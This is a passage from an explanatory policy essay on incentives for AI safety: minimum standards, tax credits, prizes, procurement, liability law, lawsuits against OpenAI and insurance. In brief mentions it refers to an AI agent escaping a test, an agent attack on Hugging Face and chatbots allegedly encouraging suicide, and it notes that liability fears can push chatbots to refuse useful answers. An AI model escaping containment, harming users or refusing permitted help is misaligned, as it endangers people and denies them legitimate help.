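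Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to sell nothing below 0.4. The product already reaches 0.5, but the rule lets the developer invest nothing and leave the specialist to bring the product up to 0.4 by itself. The developer then earns half of 0.4, or 0.2, which is more than the 0.1875 it earned before. The specialist is left with 0.2 − 0.4² = 0.04, but it stays in because walking away would earn it nothing. The minimum standard therefore lowers safety from 0.5 to 0.4.

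| Minimum standard | Developer's level (β₀) | Final safety (β₁) | Developer earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Specialist 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0 |
| Developer 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Developer 0.5, specialist 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A stricter standard of 0.8 for the specialist raises the final level. The developer still invests less than it would with no rule, just enough to stop the specialist from leaving, and takes all the profit. A standard for the developer alone never backfires in the model, though it costs the developer money.

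With both standards in the last row, safety doubles and both companies earn more than they did without regulation. The companies could agree to those levels themselves, but each would be tempted to contribute less than it promised, because it pays the whole cost of its own contribution and receives only half the revenue. The standards remove that temptation, and Laufer and colleagues call them a commitment device. They resemble the penalty that makes two rival developers willing to wait.

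The paper's full model also includes performance. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this squared form, some weak standard for the specialist backfires whenever both companies would have invested in both safety and performance without regulation. This condition fails if improving one makes the other much more expensive. Raising both standards slightly above the unregulated levels helps both companies under a similar condition, which also rules out cases where safety and performance make each other much cheaper. Backfiring does not depend on a fixed split of the revenue. The researchers also found it in simulations of 49,686 games in which the companies could bargain over their shares, under all three bargaining rules they tried.

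This effect comes from a theoretical model, and nobody has measured it in an AI market. The model treats safety as a single number that either company can raise, although a downstream company can do little about some faults that an AI model acquires in training. It also has only one developer, so no rival can win the specialist's business by offering a safer base model. Laufer and colleagues leave competition to later work.

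The model's warning about weak rules also applies less to catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons, than to everyday reliability. In the model, the developer invests in safety because customers pay for it, and a weak rule can lead it to cut that investment. Customers hardly reward the prevention of rare disasters, so there may be little such investment to cut.

A legislator setting a minimum standard for hospitals or banks that use AI should first have someone measure what their products already achieve, then set the standard above that level. The law should also require something of the upstream developer, which may otherwise leave the work to its customers.

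### Tax relief, prizes and computing time

A reward lowers the cost of complying instead of raising the cost of being caught. It also shifts the work of producing evidence to the developer, which has a reason to prove what it did if it wants the money. But the government may end up paying for ordinary product work relabeled as safety work, or for safety work the developer would have done anyway.

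Tax relief has both problems. The legal scholars Mirit Eyal and Yonathan Arbel argue in *Racing to Safety* for using the tax system to move AI development towards safety. Suppose a developer spends $200 million a year on safety research, and the government introduces a 20% tax credit. The next year the developer claims the credit on $300 million. Of the extra $100 million, $40 million is new research and $60 million is existing work on making a coding assistant follow instructions, which the developer now calls alignment. The credit costs taxpayers $60 million and produces $40 million of new research.

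The government could instead give the credit only on spending above last year's $200 million. The cost would drop to $20 million for the same new research, although $12 million of that would still reward the relabelling. A developer could also cut its safety spending one year to claim a large increase the next. Fixing the base for several years would make that harder. A developer that makes a loss owes little or no tax, so the credit would be of little use to it unless the government pays it out in cash.

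Tax officials could stop most relabelling by paying only for listed kinds of research, but a list could entrench today's favourite safety technique even if others are more promising. Bryan and Teodoridis describe a similar effect in nuclear power. In the 1950s the US government subsidised nuclear power while making it more expensive to develop reactor types that were not already advanced, and from 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission accepted only "proven reactor concepts". Light water reactors came to dominate worldwide, though experts at the time did not consider them the most promising design for safety or efficiency. One compromise is to accept any technique but require the developer to publish the results, since a company is less likely to publish work that mainly improves its product.

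Prizes avoid the accounting problem by paying for results rather than spending. Suppose a method for detecting hidden behaviour in a model would cost $20 million to develop and has a one-in-four chance of working. A company that expects no other benefit needs a prize above $20 million / 0.25 = $80 million, and more if a rival might win first. A prize can also pay for knowledge that competitors would otherwise copy for free, if the winner must share it.

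A prize organiser may pay for something a developer already has. A company that finished a winning method last year can collect an $80 million prize for no new work. It could also enter a product feature that happens to meet the criteria. The organiser can reduce both risks by choosing a problem that no known method solves and by testing entries on models the entrants have not seen. Small laboratories may still be unable to compete, because they must fund the work before they can win the prize.

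They would gain more from subsidised computing time. If a government gives a frontier developer $50 million of computing for safety research it had already planned, the developer can spend its own $50 million on training its next model, and the subsidy has then paid for faster development. Auditors would struggle to prove this from computing records alone. A university group with almost no chips has little computing to redirect in this way. Bryan and Teodoridis suggest that safety work may be easier to encourage outside the private sector, and that it benefits from collaboration between companies and universities. A government could therefore give the computing time to academics and ask developers to provide access to their models.

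Even an academic group that wants to build a better model can relabel its project as research into robustness, meaning how well a model copes with unusual inputs. Reviewers who understand the field can catch some of this relabeling, particularly if they release the computing time in stages and check the results in between.

### Government contracts

A government that buys AI can favour developers that take more care. In *AI Governance through Markets*, Tomei and colleagues include procurement, insurance, auditing and due diligence among the market pressures that could encourage responsible development.

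The size of a contract limits which safety measures a government can obtain with it. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. If a developer received the full amount and kept 30% as profit, the contract would be worth $60 million to it. The department could use that to obtain a better test or a security audit, but not a delay that would cost the developer $1 billion. A contract is worth more if other customers treat it as a mark of quality, or if the government buys for all its departments together.

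Procurement rules also tend to make buyers pay for work that developers already do. If a tender requires bidders to publish a safety framework, developers covered by SB 53 can submit the one they already have. If it awards points for spending on safety, they can count the salaries of engineers who fix ordinary software faults. A buyer gets more for its money by requiring something specific that it can check, such as a named outside test of the version it will use, and withholding part of the price until it has the results.

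In 2026 the US government used its buying power against Anthropic's limits on how its models could be used. The Defense Department wanted to be able to use the models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to remove two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that also threatened its business with military contractors. Anthropic challenged the government in court.

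OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department at almost the same time and said it contained similar limits. So the government may have objected less to the limits than to a supplier that insisted on setting them. Either way, other developers could see that they might lose far more than the contract in question by holding to a restriction.

The episode concerned limits on use, and a defence ministry may still value thorough testing because it does not want unreliable software. But a department that badly wants a product is a poor choice to enforce conditions that would delay or restrict it. A legislature that wants procurement to reward care could put the conditions in law and give someone other than the buyer the power to waive them.

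## Making developers pay for harm

Liability law lets victims sue a developer for compensation. A developer that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it, and it can choose the precautions that prevent the most harm for the money. Victims can sue even if a regulator decides not to fine the developer, or if a government department waives its own purchasing conditions because it badly wants the product.

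How strongly liability encourages developers to prevent harm depends on how often victims win. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of causing an accident that costs outsiders $500 million, and a $3 million safeguard would halve that chance. On average, the safeguard prevents $5 million of harm. If victims recover their losses in half of all cases, it saves the developer only $2.5 million, so the developer doesn't buy it. If they recover in four cases out of five, it saves $4 million and the developer buys it. Rules about proof affect how often victims win, so they can matter as much as the size of the award.

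### What the victim has to prove

Under *negligence*, a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under *strict liability*, it pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. American courts apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. *Product liability* makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product.

| | Negligence | Strict liability | Product liability |
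|---|---|---|---|
| The victim must prove | Carelessness that caused the harm | That the activity caused the harm | A product with a defect that caused the harm |
| Precautions it rewards | Those a court would expect | Any that reduce harm, including doing less | Safer designs, clearer warnings |
| If a user misused the model | The developer may owe less, or nothing if it could not foresee the misuse | Depends on the exceptions in the law | Foreseeable misuse is usually no excuse |

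Suppose releasing a model has a 10% chance of causing $100 million of harm. A standard test costs $2 million and cuts the chance to 6%. A new monitoring method that no other company uses costs another $1 million and cuts the chance further, to 4%. If courts regard the test as reasonable care, a developer that runs it owes nothing under negligence, so it has no financial reason to add the monitoring. Under strict liability, the monitoring saves the developer $2 million in expected compensation, so it buys both.

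Strict liability can also stop a release that does more harm than good. If the model would earn only $5 million, the developer would not release it under strict liability, because it would have to spend $3 million on both precautions and expect to pay $4 million in compensation. Under negligence, it would run the test, release the model and keep $3 million, leaving outsiders with $6 million of expected harm.

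Negligence is also hard to prove against a secretive company. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that liability is hard to establish after an accident because developers' safety practices are opaque. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter AI regulation, wants states to impose strict liability for catastrophic harm from frontier models and has a model bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026). A summary by the institute calls proof of negligence "an impossible burden" when the evidence is inside the developer's labs.

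Proving fault may be easier than this suggests. The law professor Anat Lior, quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), gives the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light, where a court can infer fault without looking inside the software. That inference is easy because the rule is clear, but there is no equally clear standard for how securely a developer should isolate a test of a model's hacking abilities.

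Under strict liability, a developer may hold back models that would do more good than damage, because it has to pay for all the harm but collects only part of the benefit. Ryan Calo, another law professor, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful. He expects negligence law to push companies towards better testing anyway, as it has in computer security. Ramakrishnan, the co-author of Ball's proposal to regulate companies instead of models, also defends negligence, with qualifications. Negligence is the better fit for ordinary errors, where courts can learn what careful companies do. With rare disasters, courts will have few cases to learn from and may not have heard of the most important precautions.

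### When someone else helped to cause the harm

Suppose a criminal uses a hospital's AI assistant to steal $10 million from patients. A court assigns 60% of the blame to the criminal, 25% to the hospital and 15% to the developer. If each pays only its own share, the developer owes $1.5 million. Under *joint and several liability*, the patients can collect the whole $10 million from the developer, which must then try to recover the others' shares and will probably never get the criminal's $6 million.

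Joint and several liability protects victims and gives the developer more reason to build in safeguards against misuse. But if patients always sue the richer company, the hospital has less reason to take care. The Future of Life Institute's other model bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), would authorise joint and several liability across an AI product's whole supply chain. The institute says developers now use contracts to push responsibility onto smaller businesses. Such contracts determine how the companies divide the cost, but they generally cannot stop an injured outsider from suing the developer.

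Agents make it even harder to divide blame. A cloud provider may host the model, and another company may have customised it. When an agent escapes from a test, the firm that built the test may also be partly responsible, according to a National Law Review article on insurance for AI accidents. If the developer released the model openly, it may not know who is running it. A legislature can avoid years of argument by naming one company that victims can always sue, preferably the one best able to prevent the harm.

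### European law

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products put on the market after that date. A claimant must prove that the product was defective, but not that the company was careless. If a company refuses a court's order to disclose evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The manufacturer still owes the victim full compensation if a hacker exploits the defect.

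Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), or damage to property or data that they do not use purely for work. Hugging Face is a company, so it could not have used the directive against OpenAI. If an AI agent shut down a hospital's computers, patients injured as a result could claim, but the hospital could not recover its lost income.

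Companies harmed by AI would have gained more from the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022. When claimants had to prove fault, it would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and sometimes presume that the fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. These companies therefore still depend on 27 different national laws.

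### American lawsuits

OpenAI is the main defendant in the United States. A San Francisco court is coordinating twelve cases alleging that ChatGPT reinforced delusions or encouraged suicide, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that five of the first eight involved deaths and four accused OpenAI of breaking California's law against assisting suicide.

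On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states also sued OpenAI. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), their main allegation is that the company made unfounded claims that its products were safe. The states cite OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research, which shows how a voluntary promise can acquire legal weight. The complaints also mention the Hugging Face attack, and Iowa brings a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

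After 16-year-old Adam Raine killed himself, OpenAI attributed the harm to his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. In a case about a mass shooting at Florida State University, the company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

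The courts also have to decide whether a chatbot is a product, since OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service". The closest precedent is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida case about a companion chatbot. National Law Review says the court found the chatbot to be a product because the claims concerned specific design features, but Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the court left that question open. On either reading, the ruling gives later plaintiffs only modest help, because it came at an early stage and the case settled before the court reached the merits. Developers may also invoke free speech or Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for their users' posts. National Law Review predicts that the Section 230 defence will fail.

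Most of these cases concern harm to individual users, which customers already have some reason to care about. The cases affect catastrophic risk indirectly, by establishing what counts as a product and by forcing OpenAI to hand over internal records.

### Federal proposals

Congress has not passed a general AI liability law. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would make developers civilly and criminally liable if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to install reasonable safeguards. OpenAI could hardly have denied knowing this in July, because it was testing its agents' hacking skill, so the dispute under the bill would have been about whether its safeguards were reasonable.

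Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). A Senate draft would create a duty of care for AI companies but override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The Democrats won both chambers in November. They are preparing liability legislation for the new Congress (EconoTimes, *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability*, 2026).

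### When the harm exceeds the company

All of these rules assume that the developer can pay. Suppose a developer's model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm, and a precaution costing $300 million a year would halve that chance. The precaution prevents 0.05% × $1 trillion = $500 million of expected harm a year, so it is worth taking. But if the company can lose at most $130 billion, the precaution reduces its expected losses by only 0.05% × $130 billion = $65 million. The company would therefore skip the precaution, even under strict liability with a perfect court. Liability alone would be enough only if the company could lose at least $300 million / 0.0005 = $600 billion.

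A loss of $130 billion is roughly the damage from Hurricane Katrina, which *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) puts at $125 billion. The paper cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. A company's stock market value also overstates what victims could collect, because much of it depends on staff who can leave and software that may be worth little after a disaster.

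The problem is less severe for smaller catastrophes. Trout asked whether frontier developers could pay $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Using figures from mid-2025, he concluded that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, and that many start-ups could not. OpenAI and Anthropic could have paid only if investors put in more money during the crisis. Anthropic's $81.3 billion share offering has since made a $20 billion claim much less threatening to the company, but it would cover only a small part of a $1 trillion claim.

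#### Punitive damages for smaller accidents

The law professor Weil proposes collecting damages before a catastrophe happens, because the developer might be unable to pay them afterward. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that courts should add punitive damages when a company causes a smaller accident that it can pay for, if the accident reveals the same kind of danger. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* explains that the developer should then expect to pay roughly as much as the harm it expects to cause.

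Suppose the same developer also has a 2% yearly chance of a $50 million accident, and the $300 million precaution would halve that chance too. The company could not pay $870 billion of the possible $1 trillion in harm, which leaves $870 million of expected harm a year uncovered. To recover that through the smaller accidents, a court would have to add $870 million / 0.02 = $43.5 billion in punitive damages to each award. The precaution would then save the developer about $435 million in expected punitive damages on top of the original $65 million. That is more than the $300 million price, so the developer would take the precaution.

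That award is 870 times the actual harm. The US Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation are constitutional. At nine times, the extra damages would be $450 million, and the precaution would save the developer only another $4.5 million. Weil acknowledges that current law greatly limits punitive damages. A legislature could authorise far larger awards, but courts might still strike them down.

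The developer might also prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. Suppose a $20 million filter stops every $50 million accident but doesn't make the catastrophe any less likely. The filter saves the developer about $870 million a year in expected awards, after which the $300 million precaution is again worth only $65 million to it. Weil concedes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that liability could lead companies to remove the warning signs without reducing the danger. He would therefore give heavy weight to how closely the particular small harm is correlated with the large one. Judges would need technical evidence of that correlation, which researchers don't yet have, and they would have no case to hear if the smaller accidents never happened.

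#### Shared liability among rivals

Friedman would make the other frontier developers pay whatever the responsible one cannot. Suppose four rivals each owe up to $150 billion of the excess. The precaution now saves each of them $75 million a year, or $300 million in total, and still saves the original developer $65 million. The rivals could agree to cover the $235 million that the precaution costs beyond the developer's own saving. But if one refuses, the other three save only $225 million in total, which is less than they would have to pay.

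Rivals would at least have a reason to inspect one another and share safety techniques, and they understand the technology better than most regulators. Friedman suggests explicitly exempting such agreements from antitrust law. Senator Josh Hawley, who co-wrote the bill on hacking agents, has flatly opposed exempting AI companies from it.

Each company's share would depend on its riskiness, which Friedman thinks a formula could approximate from computing power, model size and AI revenue. Because those figures measure a developer's size, a company that doubled its spending on safety would owe as much as before. The formula would therefore also have to include the results of outside inspections. To limit moral hazard, rivals could pay only after the responsible company had run out of money. Friedman worries that this might destroy a company close to a safety breakthrough, and considers a fixed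 trigger or repayable loans instead. He also accepts that the scheme is useless if courts rarely hold anyone liable.

#### Caps and government cover

Another approach is to cap a developer's liability and require it to carry insurance up to the cap. The cap makes it easier for insurers to offer cover, and the insurance guarantees victims some money. But the cap alone weakens deterrence. With a cap of $20 billion, the precaution saves the developer only $10 million, so the scheme depends on the insurer demanding it. Trout has argued for this kind of limited liability for a narrow set of catastrophes, combined with strict liability that falls on the developer alone.

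A government could cover losses above what the company can pay. If it charged nothing, taxpayers would bear the loss instead of the victims, and the developer would still decline the precaution. Trout suggests that the government charge a premium based on risk. A fair premium for the $870 billion the company cannot pay would be $870 million a year, or $435 million with the precaution.

| Arrangement | Yearly saving to the developer from the $300m precaution | What has to go right |
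|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | $65m | Nothing would be enough |
| Punitive damages of $43.5bn | About $500m | Small accidents have the same cause as the large one |
| Shared liability | $65m, plus up to $300m from rivals | All four rivals contribute |
| $20bn cap with insurance | $10m | The insurer insists on the precaution |
| Government cover at a risk-based premium | $500m | The government can estimate the risk and check the precaution |

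The premium can be charged before any accident happens, but setting it requires knowing the probability of a catastrophe, which nobody does. If officials put that probability at 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the discount for taking the precaution would fall to $43.5 million and the developer would refuse it. Officials who can verify the precaution could simply require it. Similarly, in Y. Chen's economic model of AI products, making companies pay more than the actual harm can help with ordinary losses, but regulation can do better when research is needed to reduce an extreme risk.

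### The dispute over liability shields

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a liability shield for developers that choose to be certified by private bodies under government supervision. The shield would protect certified developers from tort claims (claims for wrongful harm) over customers' misuse of their models.

Supporters of a liability shield argue that developers cannot plan around rules that juries make afterwards. Counting Florida's earlier suit, courts in nine states will now consider many of the same claims against OpenAI, and they may disagree. An uncertain standard can also make developers too cautious. A developer may be sued over one harmful medical answer from its chatbot but never over a thousand useful ones the chatbot refused to give, so it has reason to make the chatbot refuse too much. A company seeking a certificate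 knows in advance what it has to do.

The argument against protecting certified developers from liability is that they will stop once they have done enough for the certificate. Suppose a further safeguard costs $10 million and would avoid $15 million in misuse claims. A developer liable for those claims would install it, but a protected developer would save nothing by doing so and would wait until the certifier learned about the safeguard and required it. Ball himself says in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that people who want liability to drive a "race to the top" on safety "have a point".

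Scholars also disagree about how much to expect of the courts. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung argued in Lawfare that tort law is one of several useful mechanisms. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) objects that they treat it as a stopgap until proper regulation arrives. He argues that liability directly addresses the central problem, which is that developers impose risks on others without paying for them. He is right about the problem, but the trillion-dollar example shows that ordinary liability does little about the largest risks.

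A liability shield would weaken deterrence only slightly for harms large enough to ruin a developer, because a company facing ruin already ignores most of the harm. It would weaken deterrence more for accidents that cause a few billion dollars of damage, which a developer can pay for and would otherwise try to prevent. To offer predictability, a legislature could limit the shield to customer misuse that causes less than a set amount of damage, and withdraw it from a developer that concealed what it knew. Ball's version would already exclude incidents like the Hugging Face attack, which involved no customer misuse. California's SB 813 raises a milder alternative, which is to let an independent audit count as evidence of care without blocking the claim.

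Drafters of a federal law that overrides state AI rules should also specify whether it blocks lawsuits. The latest version of Trahan's FRONTIER Act would preserve state laws that are more protective, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Even a law that replaced every state's reporting rules could expressly preserve ordinary negligence claims.

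### Harms that nobody can trace or repay

A hospital that loses its records to a cyberattack may never learn which model wrote the malicious code. If victims can identify the developer only one time in ten, the developer expects to pay for a tenth of the harm. A court could multiply damages by ten in the cases it hears, but this would fall heavily on whichever company kept the best logs. Requiring every developer to log its models' activity, and to search those logs after a serious attack, would make the harm easier to trace without penalizing companies for keeping good logs.

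Courts have sometimes divided liability among companies when they could not identify which one caused the harm. In 1980 California's supreme court let a woman whose mother had taken the drug DES during pregnancy sue its manufacturers for damages in proportion to their market shares, because she could not tell whose pills had injured her. Victims of AI attacks that cannot be traced to a particular developer might recover some damages in the same way, but developers would have less incentive to prevent harm. A developer with 40% of the market that prevented $100 million of harm would save only $40 million in damages, and its rivals would save the other $60 million even if they had been careless.

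Other losses are too small or too diffuse for individual lawsuits. If a faulty agent costs ten million people $5 each, the total is $50 million, but nobody will hire a lawyer over $5. Class actions and state attorneys general can handle such cases. They would struggle with harm caused by interactions among many companies' agents because, as Trout notes, courts would probably be unable to attribute it to any one developer.

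Money cannot compensate people who have died, and after a large enough disaster there might be no functioning court to award it. For those risks, the state has to act before the harm occurs, by ordering the developer to stop or by charging for the activity itself. Trout observes that a government insurance premium for the risk of human extinction would be a tax, since nobody would be left to claim on the policy, and that the state could spend the proceeds on safety.

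## Using insurance to price and reduce risk

A private insurer can also charge for a risk before anyone comes to harm. A developer that buys liability insurance pays a premium each year, and the insurer pays the developer's victims up to an agreed limit. If careful developers pay lower premiums, a precaution saves them money even when no accident would have happened without it. But insurance also creates moral hazard, because a developer has less reason to prevent harm that its insurer will pay for, and this can leave it more careless than an uninsured one.

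Comments published as Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) argue that insurance is unlikely to work without liability. A liability insurer covers only what the developer owes, so if victims rarely win in court, the premium is small and so is any discount for taking care.

### From assessment to refusal

An insurer first assesses the applicant. According to Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026), underwriters (the people who decide whom to insure and at what price) now ask AI companies for evaluation results, records of bias tests, rules for human oversight and model cards, which describe a model and its limits. An insurer of a frontier developer could also hire experts to attack the model.

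Insurers also set conditions for coverage. Many cyber insurers refuse to cover companies that don't use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Similarly, an insurer might require a frontier developer to test its models' hacking skills in a properly sealed environment.

Next the insurer sets the premium, and during the year it checks whether the developer is still taking the precautions it promised. Car insurers make similar checks with devices that record how people drive. Trout cites an American study in which the drivers who accepted such monitoring tended to be safer already, and then became 30% safer.

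After an accident, the insurer can refuse to pay if the developer broke the policy's terms, and it can decline to renew the policy. It may also have grounds to refuse payment if the developer's application described safeguards the developer never had. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on the White House's AI task force, has suggested that insurers could give the White House accord some force in this way. An insurer might sometimes be able to deny a company's executives cover against lawsuits if the company had reported a safety problem internally, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a *Wall Street Journal* report in Hindustan Times. That would worry executives, but also give them a reason to keep problems out of the record. Refusing a claim can also leave victims unpaid, so a law could require the insurer to pay them first and let it recover the money from the developer.

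### When a precaution pays for itself

If a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm, an insurer covering that harm expects to pay 1% × $1 billion = $10 million a year. The insurer would charge more than that to cover its costs and profit, which this example ignores. If a precaution costing $3 million a year halved the risk, it would prevent $5 million of expected harm a year.

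| Developer's position | Yearly saving from the precaution | Worth $3m to the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Uninsured, able to pay $1bn | $5m | Yes |
| Uninsured, able to pay only $400m | $2m | No |
| Fully insured; insurer cannot observe the precaution | Nothing | No |
| Fully insured; insurer observes it and halves the premium | $5m | Yes |
| Fully insured; insurer half believes it and cuts the premium by a quarter | $2.5m | No |
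| Pays the first $700m itself; insurer cannot observe the precaution | $3.5m | Yes |

Full insurance cover makes a rich developer less careful if the insurer cannot observe its precautions. It makes a poorer developer more careful if the insurer can observe them and cuts the premium in return, because the premium reflects harm that the company could never have paid for on its own.

An insurer that cannot inspect can still leave part of the loss with the developer. In this example, that part would have to exceed $3 million / 0.005 = $600 million for the precaution to be worth its cost to the developer, so the policy would cover less than half of the harm. Inspection is worthwhile only if it costs less than $2 million a year, because the precaution prevents $5 million of expected harm and costs $3 million. The insurer could instead make the precaution a condition of cover, but it would still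 have to check compliance, and a rival could win the customer by dropping the condition.

### Trout's test

Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, accepts that insurance creates moral hazard and asks when it reduces harm anyway. The first step of his two-step test is to find out how far the insured company's existing incentives fall short of encouraging the level of care that would be best for society. Trout finds that AI developers' incentives fall furthest short for rare catastrophes that hurt outsiders, so insurance has the most to correct there.

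The second step is to ask whether the insurer would put in enough effort to outweigh the moral hazard. Insurers try harder when they have a lot to lose on one customer, and people in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of attention. Research on pollution insurance fits this pattern. Insurance appears to have reduced harm from catastrophic pollution, such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, but for small, frequent pollution it had a weak effect at best and sometimes seems to have made companies more careless.

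Insurers do worse when harm emerges slowly. Workers who breathed asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s sued decades later, long after a higher premium could have changed anyone's behaviour. A hidden flaw in an AI model that surfaced years after release would cause the same problem. Insurers also struggle with criminals, who change their methods in response to precautions.

The type of insurer matters too. Trout finds the best record among *mutuals*, which are owned by their customers, and among specialists that know one industry well. He expects almost nothing from a *pure captive*, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company, because it shares the parent's motives. He also prefers a single insurer to several competing ones, because competitors can copy an insurer's safety research or lure away customers it has just made safer.

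But a monopoly insurer may resist better safety practices if the law requires only reasonable care. Courts tend to judge care by what the industry normally does. If one developer adopts better monitoring and it becomes normal, developers without it look negligent, and the insurer has to pay the claims against them. Strict liability removes this problem because the industry norm no longer affects who is liable.

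### Two insurance mandates

Overconfident companies tend to buy too little insurance, so Trout would make it compulsory. He compares two versions of the law and favours the second.

| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and the businesses that deploy their models | The few developers at the frontier |
| Harm covered | Many kinds, including small, frequent accidents | Named catastrophes |
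| Required limit | About $100m | $2bn or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may exclude catastrophes | Insurers must cover, for example, failures of critical infrastructure and harm from chemical or biological weapons |
| Who may provide it | Almost any insurer, including a captive | Financially strong insurers, but no pure captives |
| What Trout expects | Insurers sell cheap cover and wait for claims data; the biggest developers insure themselves | One specialist insurer studies the risk in advance |

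The broad version covers more companies, but it would mostly pay for accidents that customers already care about, and insurers can learn about those from claims as they arrive. An insurer with $2 billion at stake on one developer has to work out how a catastrophe might happen before it receives its first claim, and it has good reason to demand precautions.

Price is a difficulty for the narrow version. Trout estimates from conversations with insurers that a few would cover catastrophes up to a few hundred million dollars, for a yearly premium of 6–10% of the limit. Cyber insurance typically costs 0.05–0.5% of the limit. At 8%, a $300 million policy would cost $24 million a year. If the true yearly chance of a full payout were 1%, the expected loss would be $3 million, and most of the premium would pay for the insurer's uncertainty. A precaution that halved the risk would reduce the premium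 only slightly unless it also made the insurer more certain.

### What happened with cyber insurance

In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss expanding the cyber insurance market. Officials hoped that insurers would learn which protections worked and reward the companies that used them. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* that the market grew but did little to improve security. Insurers relied mainly on questionnaires, and a company could truthfully report that it encrypted its data even if it did so badly. Most insurers then based the premium on revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security paid as much as before. In the $1 billion example, such a company would save nothing by taking the $3 million precaution.

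Competition discouraged insurers from checking clients more closely. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that many insurers kept using questionnaires to avoid upsetting clients. It also finds that insurers learned less from claims than they could have, because the lawyers they supplied after a break-in sometimes kept the findings out of the record so that nobody could use them in court. This reduced what the policyholder owed but made the next break-in harder to prevent.

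Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to do no better, except perhaps with visible and frequent accidents such as self-driving car crashes. Few companies report AI incidents voluntarily, experts disagree about which safeguards work, and most insurers lack the staff to judge them. Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have governments require reports, audits and tests, though they accept that regulators will also struggle to choose the right safeguards.

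Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that cyber insurers have begun to scan customers' systems continuously and now agree on some protections to require. He adds that even crude premiums discourage companies from taking too much risk. For example, a developer might earn $8 million more profit by doubling the number of agents it runs, but increase the expected harm to outsiders by $10 million. If the insurer charges by the number of agents, a $10 million increase in the premium would stop the expansion, even if the insurer knew nothing about the developer's precautions. But the premium would give the developer no reason to run its existing agents more carefully.

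Trout also points to cyber insurers' profits. In 2017 they paid claims worth only 32.4% of premiums, even though the NotPetya attack alone caused about $3 billion of insured losses. These profits are good evidence that insurers can stay solvent, partly by limiting or excluding coverage for catastrophes, but weak evidence that their customers became more secure. Trout blames insurers' heavy losses in 2020 and 2021 on the pandemic, but Schwarcz and Wolff date the surge in ransomware claims to 2019 and 2020, so the pandemic cannot explain all of it.

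Both sides support laws that require AI companies to disclose more. Strict liability for catastrophes, which Trout favours, would also give insurers less to gain from hiring lawyers and more to gain from preventing accidents.

### The nuclear precedent

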